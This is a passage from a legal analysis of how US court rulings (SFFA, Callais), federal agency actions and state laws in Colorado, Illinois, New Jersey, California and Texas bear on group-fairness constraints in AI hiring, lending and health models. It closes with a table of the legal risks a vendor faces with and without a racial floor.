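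His other objections fit some kinds of fine-tuning much better than others. Admissions are zero-sum, so favoring some applicants disadvantages the rest. A lower court had found that Harvard's policy reduced the number of Asian Americans it admitted by 11.1%. The floor in the hiring example is also zero-sum, because it takes away seven interviews from group A. But improving health advice for group B need not involve taking anything away from group A.

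Roberts also thought the universities were stereotyping by assuming that students would bring something valuable to campus just because they were of a certain race. The same objection could be made to a hiring model that learns to add points for hobbies common in group B. It doesn't apply to a medical model trained on more photographs of skin cancer on dark skin, because the developer assumes nothing about how the patients think or behave.

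The racial categories were also crude. They grouped East Asian and South Asian applicants together, and North Carolina's lawyer could not say where Middle Eastern applicants belonged. A developer who computes a racial floor has to sort everyone in the training data into categories like these, or guess their race from their names.

Finally, the programs had no end point. The universities had promised to stop considering race once enough minority students were getting in without it, but Roberts replied that aiming for a proportion is itself racial balancing. A floor arguably has a similar end point, since its multiplier λ falls to zero once the gap is small enough, but it could face the same objection.

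The Court still allows a university to consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected their life, if it credits the person's courage or determination rather than their race. Roberts added that universities could not use essays "or other means" to rebuild the system the Court had struck down. He did not say what the other means were, but a model trained to find proxies for race is an obvious candidate.

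### Whom the ruling binds

The equal protection guarantee applies to governments, including state universities, police departments and benefits agencies. Harvard is private, so the ruling in *SFFA* reached it through Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination in programs that receive federal money. Banks and colleagues point out that nobody in the case challenged the premise that conduct violating equal protection also violates Title VI. On that premise, *SFFA* also covers other private universities and most hospitals.

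Many AI developers fall outside both rules. Selling a chatbot to a federal agency at the market price doesn't generally count as receiving federal assistance. A research grant does count, but for most companies Title VI then covers only the facility that gets the money. Title VI also mostly doesn't cover hiring, which falls under Title VII. A developer is more likely to be affected by *SFFA* through its customers. If a state university buys an admissions model fine-tuned with a racial floor, rejected applicants can sue the university under the Constitution, and the university may then try to recover its losses from the developer.

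The ruling could also change how judges read the statutes that do bind private companies. In *SFFA*, Justice Neil Gorsuch compared Title VI's ban with the similar words of Title VII. The Office of Legal Counsel lists that comparison among the possible arguments against *Weber* and *Johnson*, the cases that allow some affirmative action by employers. Section 1981 already reaches private preferences directly. In June 2024 a federal appeals court held that the Fearless Fund, a private investment firm, had probably violated it by running a grant contest open only to businesses owned by Black women. (The fund later settled and ended the contest.)

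### Is a neutral rule chosen for its racial effect a racial classification?

*SFFA* dealt with universities that looked at each applicant's race. In group-aware training with group-blind use, the finished model never receives anyone's race. Banks and colleagues doubt that courts would say such a model classifies by race, even if it relies heavily on proxies, because the Supreme Court defines classification narrowly. In *Hernandez v. New York* (1991), a prosecutor removed Latino jurors, saying he doubted they would accept the official interpreter's version of Spanish testimony. Four justices called this reason race-neutral even though it might exclude a disproportionate number of Latinos. The same definition should apply whichever group the proxies favour.

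The training itself is a harder case because the developer uses racial data there. The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argued in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that not every use of race triggers strict scrutiny. For example, the census asks people their race, and police search for suspects using descriptions that include it. Hellman thinks that using race inside an algorithm to decide which other facts to rely on may also be permissible. Her argument is careful, but it predates *SFFA*, and a floor uses race for more than deciding which facts to rely on.

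A rule that classifies nobody by race still violates equal protection if a government adopted it to disadvantage a racial group. The Supreme Court has not settled whether trying to include more of one group amounts to trying to exclude another. Two disputes over selective public schools nearly led it to decide that question.

Thomas Jefferson High School in Virginia, known as TJ, dropped its admissions exam in 2020. The school board reserved places for the top 1.5% of eighth graders at each middle school and considered factors such as family income. Application readers did not know applicants' race. Asian Americans' share of offers fell from 73% to 54%, which was still above their share of applicants, about 49%. In *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the policy 2–1. The majority did not accept that wanting more Black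 and Hispanic students meant wanting to harm Asian Americans.

Boston suspended its entrance exam for three selective schools during the pandemic. It filled a fifth of the places by grades across the city and the rest by grades within each zip code. White and Asian students' combined share of places fell from 61% to 49%. In *Boston Parent Coalition for Academic Excellence v. School Committee* (2023), the First Circuit upheld this plan too, although some committee members had sent messages disparaging white residents. The court ruled six months after *SFFA* and did not think *SFFA* had changed the law on neutral criteria.

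The Supreme Court declined to hear either case in 2024, which sets no precedent. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, dissented both times. He objected most strongly to measuring harm by a group's share of applicants. In his example, a coach drops several Black players from a basketball team to please white parents and invents a neutral excuse. Black students were heavily overrepresented on the team and may still be overrepresented afterward, but the coach has plainly discriminated. Justice Neil Gorsuch said he shared Alito's concerns about the Boston case but saw less need to hear it because the city had replaced the plan.

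Alito's example is convincing about the coach, who had no reason except race, but less convincing about the schools. Comparing each group's share before and after the change treats the old exam as the correct standard, and *Griggs* shows that an old standard can be unfair. Precedent also supports the schools. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the fair housing case, the Court said that housing authorities may use race-neutral tools to foster diversity. Scalia himself wrote in 1989 that a state may undo the effects of past discrimination by neutral means, such as a preference for small or new businesses. Justice Brett Kavanaugh quoted this view approvingly in *SFFA*.

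### Group-blind models under the school cases

Suppose the employer in the hiring example is a city, and the two groups are racial. Group A makes up 60% of the applicants. The base model gives it 72 of the 100 interviews, and the model with the floor gives it 65. On the Fourth Circuit's measure, group A has suffered no adverse effect, because it still gets more than 60% of the interviews. On Alito's measure, it has, because it lost seven interviews. Even the worst-off rule, which splits the interviews 60 to 40, would pass the Fourth Circuit's measure, though a rule that gave group A fewer than 60 would fail it.

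The city would still have a weaker case than the school boards. A board can defend reserving places for the best students at every middle school without mentioning race, because the policy rewards students who did well with what their school offered. A training program with a binding racial floor makes many small adjustments, some of which serve only to raise group B's selection rate. If the finished model prefers applicants who list a certain sport, the city may be unable to justify that preference on any other ground.

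The city could avoid most of this by choosing a criterion first and checking its effects afterwards. For example, it might stop giving credit for unpaid internships because they favour applicants with rich parents and have little to do with the job, even if it knew that group B would benefit. This is close to what the schools did, and it would survive under the two appeals court rulings. It might not survive under Alito's view if emails showed that the city had chosen the internship criterion only after testing forty criteria for their racial effect.

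### What the Court did in *Callais*

After the 2020 census, Louisiana drew a map with one majority-Black district among its six congressional seats. A federal judge found that the map probably violated Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, which bans voting rules that result in less opportunity for a racial group. The state then drew a second majority-Black district, which stretched some 250 miles, and other voters sued because the state had used race to draw it. The Supreme Court ruled for those voters, 6–3, in *Louisiana v. Callais* on April 29, 2026.

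The majority accepted that complying with Section 2 can be a compelling interest, which might have added a third item to the list in *SFFA*. But it also narrowed the statute, so that a state now violates Section 2 only if the circumstances support a strong inference that it discriminated intentionally. Louisiana's first map did not violate Section 2 under that standard, so the state did not need a second majority-Black district and had no justification for using race. In dissent, Justice Elena Kagan wrote that the majority had replaced Congress's effects test with a purpose test that the Court preferred.

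Some of *Callais* reads like a discussion of model training. Alito, now writing for the majority, described a mapmaker's program as a set of parameters, such as equal population, compactness and protection for incumbents. He wrote that a minority voter is entitled to whatever chance of winning the state's permissible criteria produce, "nothing less and nothing more." If a state's algorithm produces many maps with majority-minority districts and the state rejects every one without a legitimate reason, he added, that would support a strong inference of racial motive.

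In that hypothetical, the state discriminates when it chooses among the results, even though nobody programs race into the algorithm. The Court now treats harmful and helpful uses of race alike, so the same reasoning should apply to a city that trains thirty models without racial data and picks one solely because it gives group B the most interviews.

Plaintiffs' experts can generate millions of district maps, but the Court now counts an alternative map as evidence only if they drew it without using race and it meets all of the state's lawful goals just as well. If judges applied this rule to Title VII cases, a model trained with a racial floor could not be used to prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists, because racial data helped to produce it. An expert would have to train models without using race, varying the features, the data or the random starting point, and measure the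 results by race only at the end. This would be out of reach for many plaintiffs who cannot get the training data or pay for the computing.

The Supreme Court's statement in the opinion that "any use of race in government decisionmaking generally triggers strict scrutiny" threatens group-aware training more directly. Read literally, it would cover a public agency that uses racial labels to calculate a floor, even if the finished model never receives those labels. But the statement is background in a case about a state that set out to make a district more than half Black. The Court also repeated that a state may draw districts for partisan advantage while knowing that most of the affected voters are Black. Knowing a model's racial effect is therefore different from choosing the model to produce that effect, so an audit alone should not trigger strict scrutiny.

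Five weeks later, the Supreme Court in *Allen v. Milligan* (2026), a dispute over Alabama's districts, described *Callais* as resolving a tension between voting claims and "our colorblind Constitution". Banks and colleagues say a majority had never before used that phrase with approval. It shows where the Court is heading, but it appears in passing in an unsigned emergency order. According to the Supreme Court's docket (2026), the order paused a lower court's ruling while the state appealed, and three justices dissented. (The Court's better-known 2023 decision in *Allen v. Milligan* went against Alabama.)

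### The Office of Legal Counsel's argument

A week after that order, the Office of Legal Counsel applied the same reasoning to employment. Its June 9 opinion starts from Scalia's argument that the government may not push employers to make decisions based on race.

The opinion's most important claim for developers is that even a neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, and that the victims are the members of the group that is "balanced down." On this view, group-blind use does not shield anyone from liability. A floor that moves seven interviews would discriminate against group A, and so might removing internships or reweighting old CVs if the developer did it to alter the racial balance.

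The support for this claim is weak. The office cites the passage in *Callais* about governments that use race, and says the same applies to anyone acting at a government's behest. It also cites Alito's dissent in the TJ case, but a dissent from a decision not to hear a case is not law, and the two appeals courts that ruled on selective schools reached the opposite conclusion. The opinion relies on *Inclusive Communities* for limits on disparate-impact claims but does not discuss what the Court said there about race-neutral tools.

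The office would let Congress keep disparate-impact liability as a way to detect hidden intentional discrimination, much as *Callais* did with Section 2, but it sets three limits.

An employer would need only a rational business reason for its practice. The office presumes that aptitude tests, background checks, SAT scores and high school graduation requirements are related to the job. This is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, in which the employer, Duke Power, lost over two requirements of this kind. The office replies that *Griggs* involved a serious risk of intentional discrimination, because Duke Power had rigidly segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. But the Court did not rely on any such intent when it ruled against the company.

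Plaintiffs would also have to show, from their first court filing, that the particular practice caused the gap. A rejected applicant who has never seen the employer's model would need facts suggesting that the model, rather than the applicant pool or a recruiter, caused it.

Finally, plaintiffs would have to prove that an alternative works equally well, including on cost. If that is reasonably debatable, the employer wins. The less discriminatory model described earlier advances 290 men and 250 women and predicts performance as accurately as the original. But the employer could object that retraining and testing it costs money, or that its accuracy in next year's applicant pool is uncertain, and very few alternatives would overcome both objections.

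Together, these positions seem to put even a careful employer at legal risk when an equally good model with a smaller racial gap is available. The office counts refusing that model as evidence of discrimination, but its statement about neutral actions seems to make adopting the model to shrink the gap discrimination too. An employer could avoid this problem by pointing to some other reason for the change, but employers usually look for an alternative because they want a smaller gap.

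The opinion also says that white and male workers can bring disparate-impact claims, and that employers cannot defeat such a claim by citing racial diversity as a business reason. *Ames* makes the first point likely, though it concerned only disparate treatment. A group-blind model that disadvantages white applicants could therefore lead to both kinds of claim.

None of this binds a court. It does tell employers and vendors what to expect from federal enforcement.

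### What the EEOC has done since

The EEOC has followed the opinion in stages. It withdrew its affirmative action guidelines in the summer, then voted on October 28 to rescind its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records, effective immediately. In that guidance, it had warned employers that rejecting everyone with a criminal record could have an unlawful disparate impact. The Office of Legal Counsel had criticised similar advice. The EEOC also said that employers need not abandon lawful practices they had adopted because of the guidance.

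The EEOC may also collect less data. According to Seyfarth, one proposal would end the government's most comprehensive source of data on the race and sex of American workers. Seyfarth also reports that when Commissioner Kotagal defended the data as useful for disparate-impact analysis, Chair Andrea Lucas replied by citing the June opinion. The commissioners' 2–1 vote did not itself end the data collection.

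The Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule, are close to being rescinded. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposed rescission has reached the White House for review, though no final rule appears to have followed by early December. Employers may benefit less than they expect. Ogletree Deakins notes that rescission would remove the safe harbor for employers that validate their tests, but not the risk of a lawsuit.

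### Does *Callais* govern employment?

Former EEOC officials, including former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a rebuttal to the opinion on July 1, which Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises. They argue that Title VII has never been limited to intentional discrimination, because since 1964 it has also banned practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. They object that the office relied on a concurrence no other justice joined and ignored the *Ricci* majority, which had already reconciled the statute's bans on intentional discrimination and disparate impact. In their view, *Callais* concerned deliberate racial line-drawing by a state and gives no reason to narrow employment discrimination law. They also say the office offers no evidence that disparate-impact law pressures employers into making racial decisions.

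They worry about AI in particular because disparate-impact law is one of the few rules that make employers check whether automated screening creates unjustified barriers. The opinion would let employers use tools that nobody has properly validated.

*Callais* provides another argument for their side. The Court read Section 2 narrowly partly because Congress had passed it to enforce the Fifteenth Amendment, which bans only intentional discrimination in voting. A ban on mere disparate impact would have exceeded Congress's power to enforce the amendment. This part of the reasoning does not apply to private employers, because Congress regulated them mainly under its power over interstate commerce, which has no such limit.

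*Callais* might also affect Title VII and the Fair Housing Act. Banks and colleagues agree that the decision leaves both statutes untouched by its terms, but they don't find this very reassuring. Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act was perhaps Congress's clearest instruction to pay attention to racial effects. Since Section 2 could not justify Louisiana's map, they doubt that the less certain basis for disparate impact in other statutes would do any better. They think the Court could strike down the disparate-impact provisions or, as in *Callais*, keep them and reinterpret them to require something close to intent. Either way, companies would lose their legal reason for correcting a racial gap.

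They describe this outcome to oppose it, and see the greatest danger in voluntary corrections. Fixing a racial gap requires thinking about race, and the Court's recent reasoning targets that step. A company that never tests its model might then appear to face less legal risk than one that tests it and acts on the results.

The former officials describe the law a trial judge has to apply today, since neither *SFFA* nor *Callais* interpreted Title VII. Banks and colleagues are making a prediction, which the votes in *Callais* make reasonable. But even if they are right, the Constitution itself would not forbid a private developer from using a group welfare constraint. The prohibition would come from Title VII or Section 1981, and the developer could no longer argue in its defence that it was avoiding disparate-impact liability.

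### Government contracting as a safer footing

Before *SFFA*, Ho and Xiang (2020) predicted in *Affirmative Algorithms* that courts would see fairness methods as affirmative action, based largely on the admissions cases. At the time, a public university could consider race as part of a flexible judgment about each applicant, but it could not add a fixed number of points. The University of Michigan lost a case in 2003 because it gave minority applicants 20 points on a 150-point scale. Any weight in a model is a number, so every group-aware model looks more like the point system than like flexible judgment.

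They did not think developers could avoid legal risk by using race only in training. A judge who sees that the model replaces race with proxies for a racial purpose may still call it affirmative action. They cited the Supreme Court's remark in 2016 that Texas's plan to admit the top tenth of every high school class could not be understood apart from its purpose of raising minority enrolment, although the plan itself was not before the Court. Group-blind methods also tend to sacrifice accuracy, fairness or both unnecessarily, which makes it harder to argue that they are narrowly tailored.

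The proposed alternative came from cases about government contracts. In *Richmond v. J.A. Croson Co.* (1989), the Court struck down a city's quota for minority-owned builders but left room for governments to remedy discrimination they could identify. Some governments then commissioned studies comparing minority firms' share of contracts with their share of qualified firms. Where the evidence was strong enough, courts allowed measures they would not have accepted in admissions, such as a price adjustment that let a minority-owned firm win with a somewhat higher bid.

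Ho and Xiang liked this approach because it tells developers how large a correction should be, a choice they otherwise make with little legal guidance. If a university could show that its preference for alumni's children put minority applicants at an average disadvantage of 20 points, it would have grounds for giving those applicants 20 points. The approach also gives institutions a reason to investigate their own bias, while a rule against considering race at all encourages them to ignore it.

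Suppose a city trains a hiring model on its past interview scores. An audit finds that its interviewers rated Black applicants four points lower than white applicants who later performed equally well, and witnesses explain how this happened. The city adds four points to the Black applicants' scores until the old scores are no longer in the training data. This correction is tied to an identified wrong, limited to its measured size, and temporary. A four-fifths floor on selection rates is none of these, because it would require the same ratio from a city that had never discriminated.

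Remedying identified discrimination is still a compelling interest, though *SFFA* abolished the alternative approach. *Callais* restated that the government must identify the specific discrimination and the scope of the injury, and must have a strong basis in evidence that its remedy is necessary. General discrimination in an industry or region and the effects of discrimination in society at large do not qualify.

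The contracting programs themselves have fared worse in court. Ho and Xiang admitted that the doctrine was unstable and that stricter rulings could undo their proposal. Even before *SFFA*, a federal appeals court had struck down a Defense Department bidding preference because the studies behind it were too weak. Three weeks after *SFFA*, a federal judge in Tennessee barred the Small Business Administration from presuming that members of certain racial groups were disadvantaged, in a program that another appeals court had upheld in 2016. A developer relying on a contracting case from before 2023 should check whether courts still follow it.

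Showing who discriminated is a larger difficulty. The Court in *Croson* suggested that a city may act if it was a "passive participant" in private discrimination, but the city still has to identify that discrimination. Ho and Xiang give the example of an agency that trains a hiring model on data from a technology company. The bias may come from the company's hiring, and the agency will struggle to show that the agency itself was responsible. With a language model, the bias may come from text that millions of strangers wrote, and neither the developer nor its customers could trace it to discrimination of their own.

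## Can governments require, permit or forbid group protections in AI models?

The Constitution leaves a private developer mostly free to choose its training objective, but a state that dictates the objective must comply with the equal protection guarantee. In April 2026 xAI, the maker of Grok, filed a lawsuit accusing Colorado of doing this by law, and the Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later. Colorado has since replaced the law, and no court has ruled on the accusation.

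### What Colorado's 2024 act required

The act, SB 24-205, covered AI systems that make, or play a substantial part in making, decisions about jobs, loans, housing, medical care and similar matters. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable algorithmic discrimination, which the act defined as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavors a person or group because of a protected trait. A deployer could show reasonable care by running a risk management program that followed a voluntary federal framework, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

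The definition exempted a system that a company used solely to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants, if the aim was to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. Another exemption let companies test their own systems for bias.

The act never took effect. Governor Jared Polis expressed reservations when he signed it, and the legislature later postponed it to June 30, 2026. Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would have enforced it, called it "really problematic" in August 2025. xAI quotes that remark in its complaint against him.

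### The case against the act

Besides its free-speech claim, xAI argued that Colorado was regulating business outside its borders. The company has no offices in Colorado, but the act applied whenever an AI system affected a Colorado resident. xAI also argued that terms such as "historical discrimination" were too vague to follow, and that the act violated equal protection by punishing some discrimination and approving of the rest.

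That last claim allowed the federal government to join the case, because the Civil Rights Act gives it a right to join equal protection cases of general public importance. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the duty of care violated equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparities, which they could do only by discriminating. It also argued that the exemption authorized discrimination in the name of diversity.

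The claim about the duty applies Scalia's argument in *Ricci* to software. In its complaint, quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the department predicts that deployers would adjust their systems to remove every disparity until "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance." In the department's hiring example, a tool disadvantages white applicants, and correcting the disparity harms applicants of other races.

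Suppose 600 white applicants and 400 others compete for 100 interviews, and the tool picks 45 white applicants (7.5%) and 55 others (13.75%). To bring the white rate up to four-fifths of the rate for others, the employer has to interview 55 white applicants and 45 others, so ten people who are not white lose their interviews.

The example works because the number of interviews is fixed, but much of what the act covered has no such limit. If a lender's model underestimates how reliably one group repays, the lender can approve more people from that group without turning anyone else down. A hospital can also fix a diagnostic tool that misses disease in women without missing more of it in men.

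The example also assumes that the act required the employer to correct the gap, which was true only if the gap was "unlawful". If the tool's criteria predict job performance and no equally good alternative exists, the gap is lawful under the usual test and the employer could have left it alone. If the tool gives credit for something irrelevant, such as a hobby, the employer can remove that criterion. Ten people may still lose interviews, but they had no right to an advantage from an unlawful criterion. If the employer instead adds points for white applicants, it treats the others differently because of race, which the act's definition also covered. On this reading, the act could not have required an employer to violate federal law.

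The department's best reply is that nobody would know in advance which gaps were unlawful. Deployers had to act on risks "without any judicial finding of unlawfulness" or face penalties, so a cautious company might remove every gap. That worry is reasonable, but it applies equally to every disparate-impact statute, including Title VII. Colorado's act was milder than most in one respect, because a deployer with a sound risk management program could comply without reaching any particular selection rate. The example also shows that the duty protected white applicants as much as anyone else.

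The exemption is the easier provision to challenge because it did not treat everyone alike, but it was narrower than its critics suggested. The introduction to xAI's complaint quotes the words about diversity and historical discrimination but omits those about expanding a pool. An employer that used AI to find candidates at more colleges would have qualified, much like the employer in *Duffy* that advertised nationally. A minimum interview rate probably would not have qualified, because it affects selection among people already in the pool. The act did not make clear whether a university could read "participant pool" broadly enough to include its entering class.

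In employment, Colorado's exemption could have authorized little, because Section 708 of Title VII overrides any state law that purports to "require or permit" something Title VII prohibits. An employer that relied on the exemption to prefer women would have avoided a state penalty but still lost in federal court.

Whether the exemption violated the Constitution is less clear. A state generally doesn't have to ban private discrimination, so it can usually ban some and leave the rest. But in *Reitman v. Mulkey* (1967), the Supreme Court struck down a California constitutional amendment that protected owners who refused to sell or rent to people because of race. The Court found that the amendment encouraged owners to discriminate. The department could argue that Colorado did something similar by exempting one motive. If the department had won only on that point, however, a court could have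 removed the exemption and kept the duty.

### What replaced it

On May 14, 2026, Polis signed SB 26-189, which repeals the 2024 act's requirements and takes effect on January 1, 2027. The new law imposes no duty of care and requires no impact assessments. Developers must give deployers documentation on a system's intended uses, training data and known risks. Deployers must tell people that they use an automated system. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the system's role, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The person can then ask to correct false data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a human reconsider the decision.

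Colorado therefore no longer requires developers to reduce any disparity. The old exemption limited that duty, so it no longer has any effect.

The new law still affects who pays if somebody sues under the state's existing discrimination statutes. Courts must divide liability between developer and deployer by relative fault. If a rejected applicant wins $100,000 and the court assigns 60% of the fault to the developer, the developer owes $60,000 and the employer owes $40,000. Neither has to cover the other's share. A contract in which the employer promises to pay the developer's share is void. A developer is generally not liable if the employer used the model in a way the developer neither intended nor documented.

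Goodwin expects this to push companies to do the testing that the law no longer requires. It may also make them more cautious about group welfare constraints, because the rule applies to whoever wins the discrimination claim. If someone in group A loses an interview because of the floor in the earlier hiring example, the vendor that wrote the floor is an obvious candidate for most of the fault. If the employer asked for the floor in writing, the employer would presumably bear more of the fault.

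Under the statute, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model counts as a developer if it deliberately changes the model's intended use so that it becomes a covered tool, for example by turning a general chatbot into a CV ranker. Adding a floor to a model that already ranks CVs may not meet that test, because the intended use stays the same, but a firm that sells the resulting model is a developer either way. Byte Back (2026) reports that draft rules from August would extend obligations to "midstream developers". The maker of a consumer chatbot can stay outside the law if its acceptable-use policy forbids using the output for these decisions. xAI would have trouble relying on that exemption while it promotes Grok for screening CVs.

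### Where the lawsuit stands

On April 27, 2026, a magistrate judge approved an agreement to pause the case. Weiser may not investigate or punish violations of the old act, or of any replacement passed in the same session, if they occur before the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction or within 14 days afterward. xAI has 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules to make that request. The docket showed no such request by mid-November.

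The state must adopt the rules by January 1. It published an interim draft on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. The new law will therefore probably take effect while the attorney general still cannot enforce it. In the meantime, rejected applicants can sue under the older discrimination statutes because the order restrains only the attorney general.

The state has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this promise is not binding and that the state has not explained what the phrase means.

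xAI and the department may have to rewrite their complaints, which mostly attack provisions that no longer exist. Colorado never defended the old duty on the merits, so other states that want to copy it have no ruling to go by.

### Federal pressure against group protections

An executive order binds federal agencies, which decide which cases to bring, which regulations to keep and which software to buy. It can't repeal a statute or require a private company to retrain a model.

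Executive Order 14281, from April 2025, set a policy of ending disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". It directed agencies to give such cases low priority and the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state disparate-impact laws. The June 9 opinion on Title VII follows the same policy.

In December 2025 the Justice Department carried out another part of the order by repealing its disparate-impact rules under Title VI without asking for public comment. The rules had covered programs the department funds, including many police departments. Private plaintiffs already could not enforce the rules, so after the repeal nobody can bring an impact claim under them. A police department that buys a biased risk-scoring model can still face claims of intentional discrimination. Other agencies have their own Title VI rules, so a hospital or university has to check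 the rules of each agency that funds it.

The Office of Legal Counsel's June 12, 2026 opinion against disparate-impact liability in lending has a stronger textual argument than its opinion on Title VII. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" a trait and has no phrase like "otherwise adversely affect", which the Supreme Court has treated as a sign that Congress cared about effects. But a Senate committee endorsed an effects test in 1976, and regulators used one for decades. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved to remove the effects test from the regulation it writes under the statute. It also moved to stop for-profit lenders from using race or sex as criteria in special-purpose credit programs, which the statute allows for groups with unmet needs.

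The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has also stopped treating a disparate impact as a violation of Section 5 of the FTC Act, the general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. It will still bring disparate-treatment claims over credit. It also agreed to relax some obligations it had imposed on car dealers in earlier cases based on statistical disparities.

These changes mostly remove a reason to correct a model. The FTC has also proposed to treat some corrections as unlawful.

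### Can a bias correction deceive consumers?

In December 2025, Executive Order 14365 directed the FTC to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that require developers to alter a model's "truthful outputs". The agency published a proposal on July 1, 2026 and took comments through July. The FTC (2026) named Colorado as a state that appears to coerce companies into changing outputs for ideological reasons. Rozen and Godoy (2026) report in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* that the proposal could apply to companies that train chatbots to avoid discriminatory answers.

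The argument is that AI companies lead people to expect a system to pursue the user's goal as accurately as it can. A company that secretly trains the system towards another goal misleads them, which is unlawful if the deception matters to their decisions. Under this theory, an unintended model error is not deception, and complying with a state law does not excuse deception. Disclosure prevents deception only if people notice it, so a line buried in the terms of service may not be enough. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) warns that the theory could reach companies that fine-tune another firm's model as well as those that build one.

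For example, if a vendor advertises "the most accurate ranking of your applicants" and does not mention a floor that moves seven interviews, the employer could fairly say it was misled. The theory is much weaker against the health chatbot described earlier, which a developer fine-tuned to make fewer mistakes about group B. Users of a medical chatbot already want correct answers, and the training serves that goal.

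The hard cases are disputes about what accuracy means. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, argues that every model reflects its makers' choices, so there is no "unaltered" version to return to. A fine-tuned model does have an earlier version, but if that version learned from managers who underrated group B, correcting this makes the model more accurate. The State Attorneys General (2026) similarly reject the premise that AI outputs are inherently neutral and reliable.

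The FTC's claim to override state law is weaker than its deception theory. The FTC Act does not expressly displace state laws, so the agency would have to show that a state law conflicts with the Act. A developer can usually obey both federal and state law by correcting the model and disclosing the correction. The FTC could answer that state liability interferes with federal policy by encouraging companies to make changes they cannot easily explain. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, argues that any federal override of state AI laws has to come from Congress.

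### Selling to the federal government

The government has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator. Executive Order 14319, from July 2025, requires agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The neutrality principle bars developers from deliberately building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of such an ideology. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write the principles into their contracts and to collect documents such as acceptable-use policies and summaries of how a model works.

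A developer can avoid these terms by not selling to the government. If it does sell, a written principle such as "give extra weight to the interests of Muslim users" would be hard to reconcile with the terms, while "avoid stereotypes about any religion" is easier to defend. The order covers language models, so it doesn't apply to a simple statistical model that ranks applicants.

The largest financial risk comes from the False Claims Act. A contractor that knowingly makes a false statement that matters to payment can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. An employee, such as the engineer who wrote the reward rubric, can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money. Under a January 2025 order, contractors must also certify that they run no diversity programs that violate federal discrimination law. A contractor that sets a racial minimum in its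 own hiring could face a claim that its certification was false.

The government would have to prove more than that a contractor misread the law. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the test is what the company actually believed. A contractor has a good defense if its lawyers honestly concluded that its training was lawful, but not if its engineers wrote "this is basically a quota, don't tell the agency."

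### States that still police disparities

California, Illinois and New Jersey all let people bring disparate-impact claims under state law, whatever federal agencies do. California's October 2025 employment regulations make a company's bias testing, or its failure to test, relevant to its defense. Starting January 1, 2027, separate privacy rules will require many businesses to let people opt out of fully automated decisions or appeal to a human. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes an exception for hiring tools that only assess ability, if they work and do not unlawfully discriminate, which gives companies that want the exception a reason to look for disparities.

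Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. It also bans using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. The zip-code ban applies whichever group benefits, so an employer that corrects a model to comply with the first rule could violate the second if the model learns to favor group B's neighborhoods.

New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules in December 2025 that cover automated hiring tools. The rules implement the same discrimination statute under which Christopher Massey, the white deputy police chief, sued his borough. The statute can therefore support claims both by the group a model disadvantages and by the people who lose out when the employer corrects the model. California has a similar combination in its public sector, because its constitution has banned racial and sex preferences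 by state agencies since 1996.

States can also use their own consumer-protection statutes, many of which resemble Section 5. In July 2025, Massachusetts settled with the student lender Earnest for $2.5 million over claims including that its underwriting model unfairly harmed Black and Hispanic applicants. The FTC has abandoned this approach, but its decision does not bind the states. The ACLU (2026) points out that state rules on algorithmic discrimination cover fields where discrimination law has long applied to human decisions.

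Texas's AI statute, in force since January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying a system with intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. Under the statute, disparate impact alone does not prove intent, which protects a vendor whose model harms a group by accident. The rule gives much less protection to a vendor that trains a model to help a group, because a weight or floor for that group is direct evidence that the vendor meant to treat it differently. The state would still have to show that the discrimination was unlawful under another statute.

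### One model, claims from both sides

Suppose a California vendor sells the hiring model from the earlier example nationwide, and the groups are racial. The vendor must decide whether to include the floor for group B.

| Where the risk comes from | Original model (72–28) | Model with the floor (65–35) |
|---|---|---|
| Federal courts | Impact claims by group B | Treatment claims by group A |
| Illinois and New Jersey | Impact claims by group B under state law | Treatment claims by group A under state law |
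| Colorado | A share of any award to group B | A share of any award to group A |
| Texas attorney general | Little, without evidence of intent | The floor is evidence of intent |
| FTC, if it adopts its proposal | Little | A deception claim if the vendor hid the floor |
| Federal agency as customer | Little | Contract and false-claims risk if the product is a language model |

The right-hand column lists more risks, including the kind of claim that federal agencies now mainly bring. The original model is still risky, because a private class action over thousands of rejected applications could easily cost more than anything the FTC does, though Group B would have to win it. After *Mobley*, applicants in other states may also be able to sue under California law.

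Selling the floor only in Illinois and New Jersey would not help the vendor much. Title VII applies there too, and under Section 708 a state law cannot excuse a preference that Title VII forbids. Plaintiffs could also compare the version sold in those two states with the version sold elsewhere.

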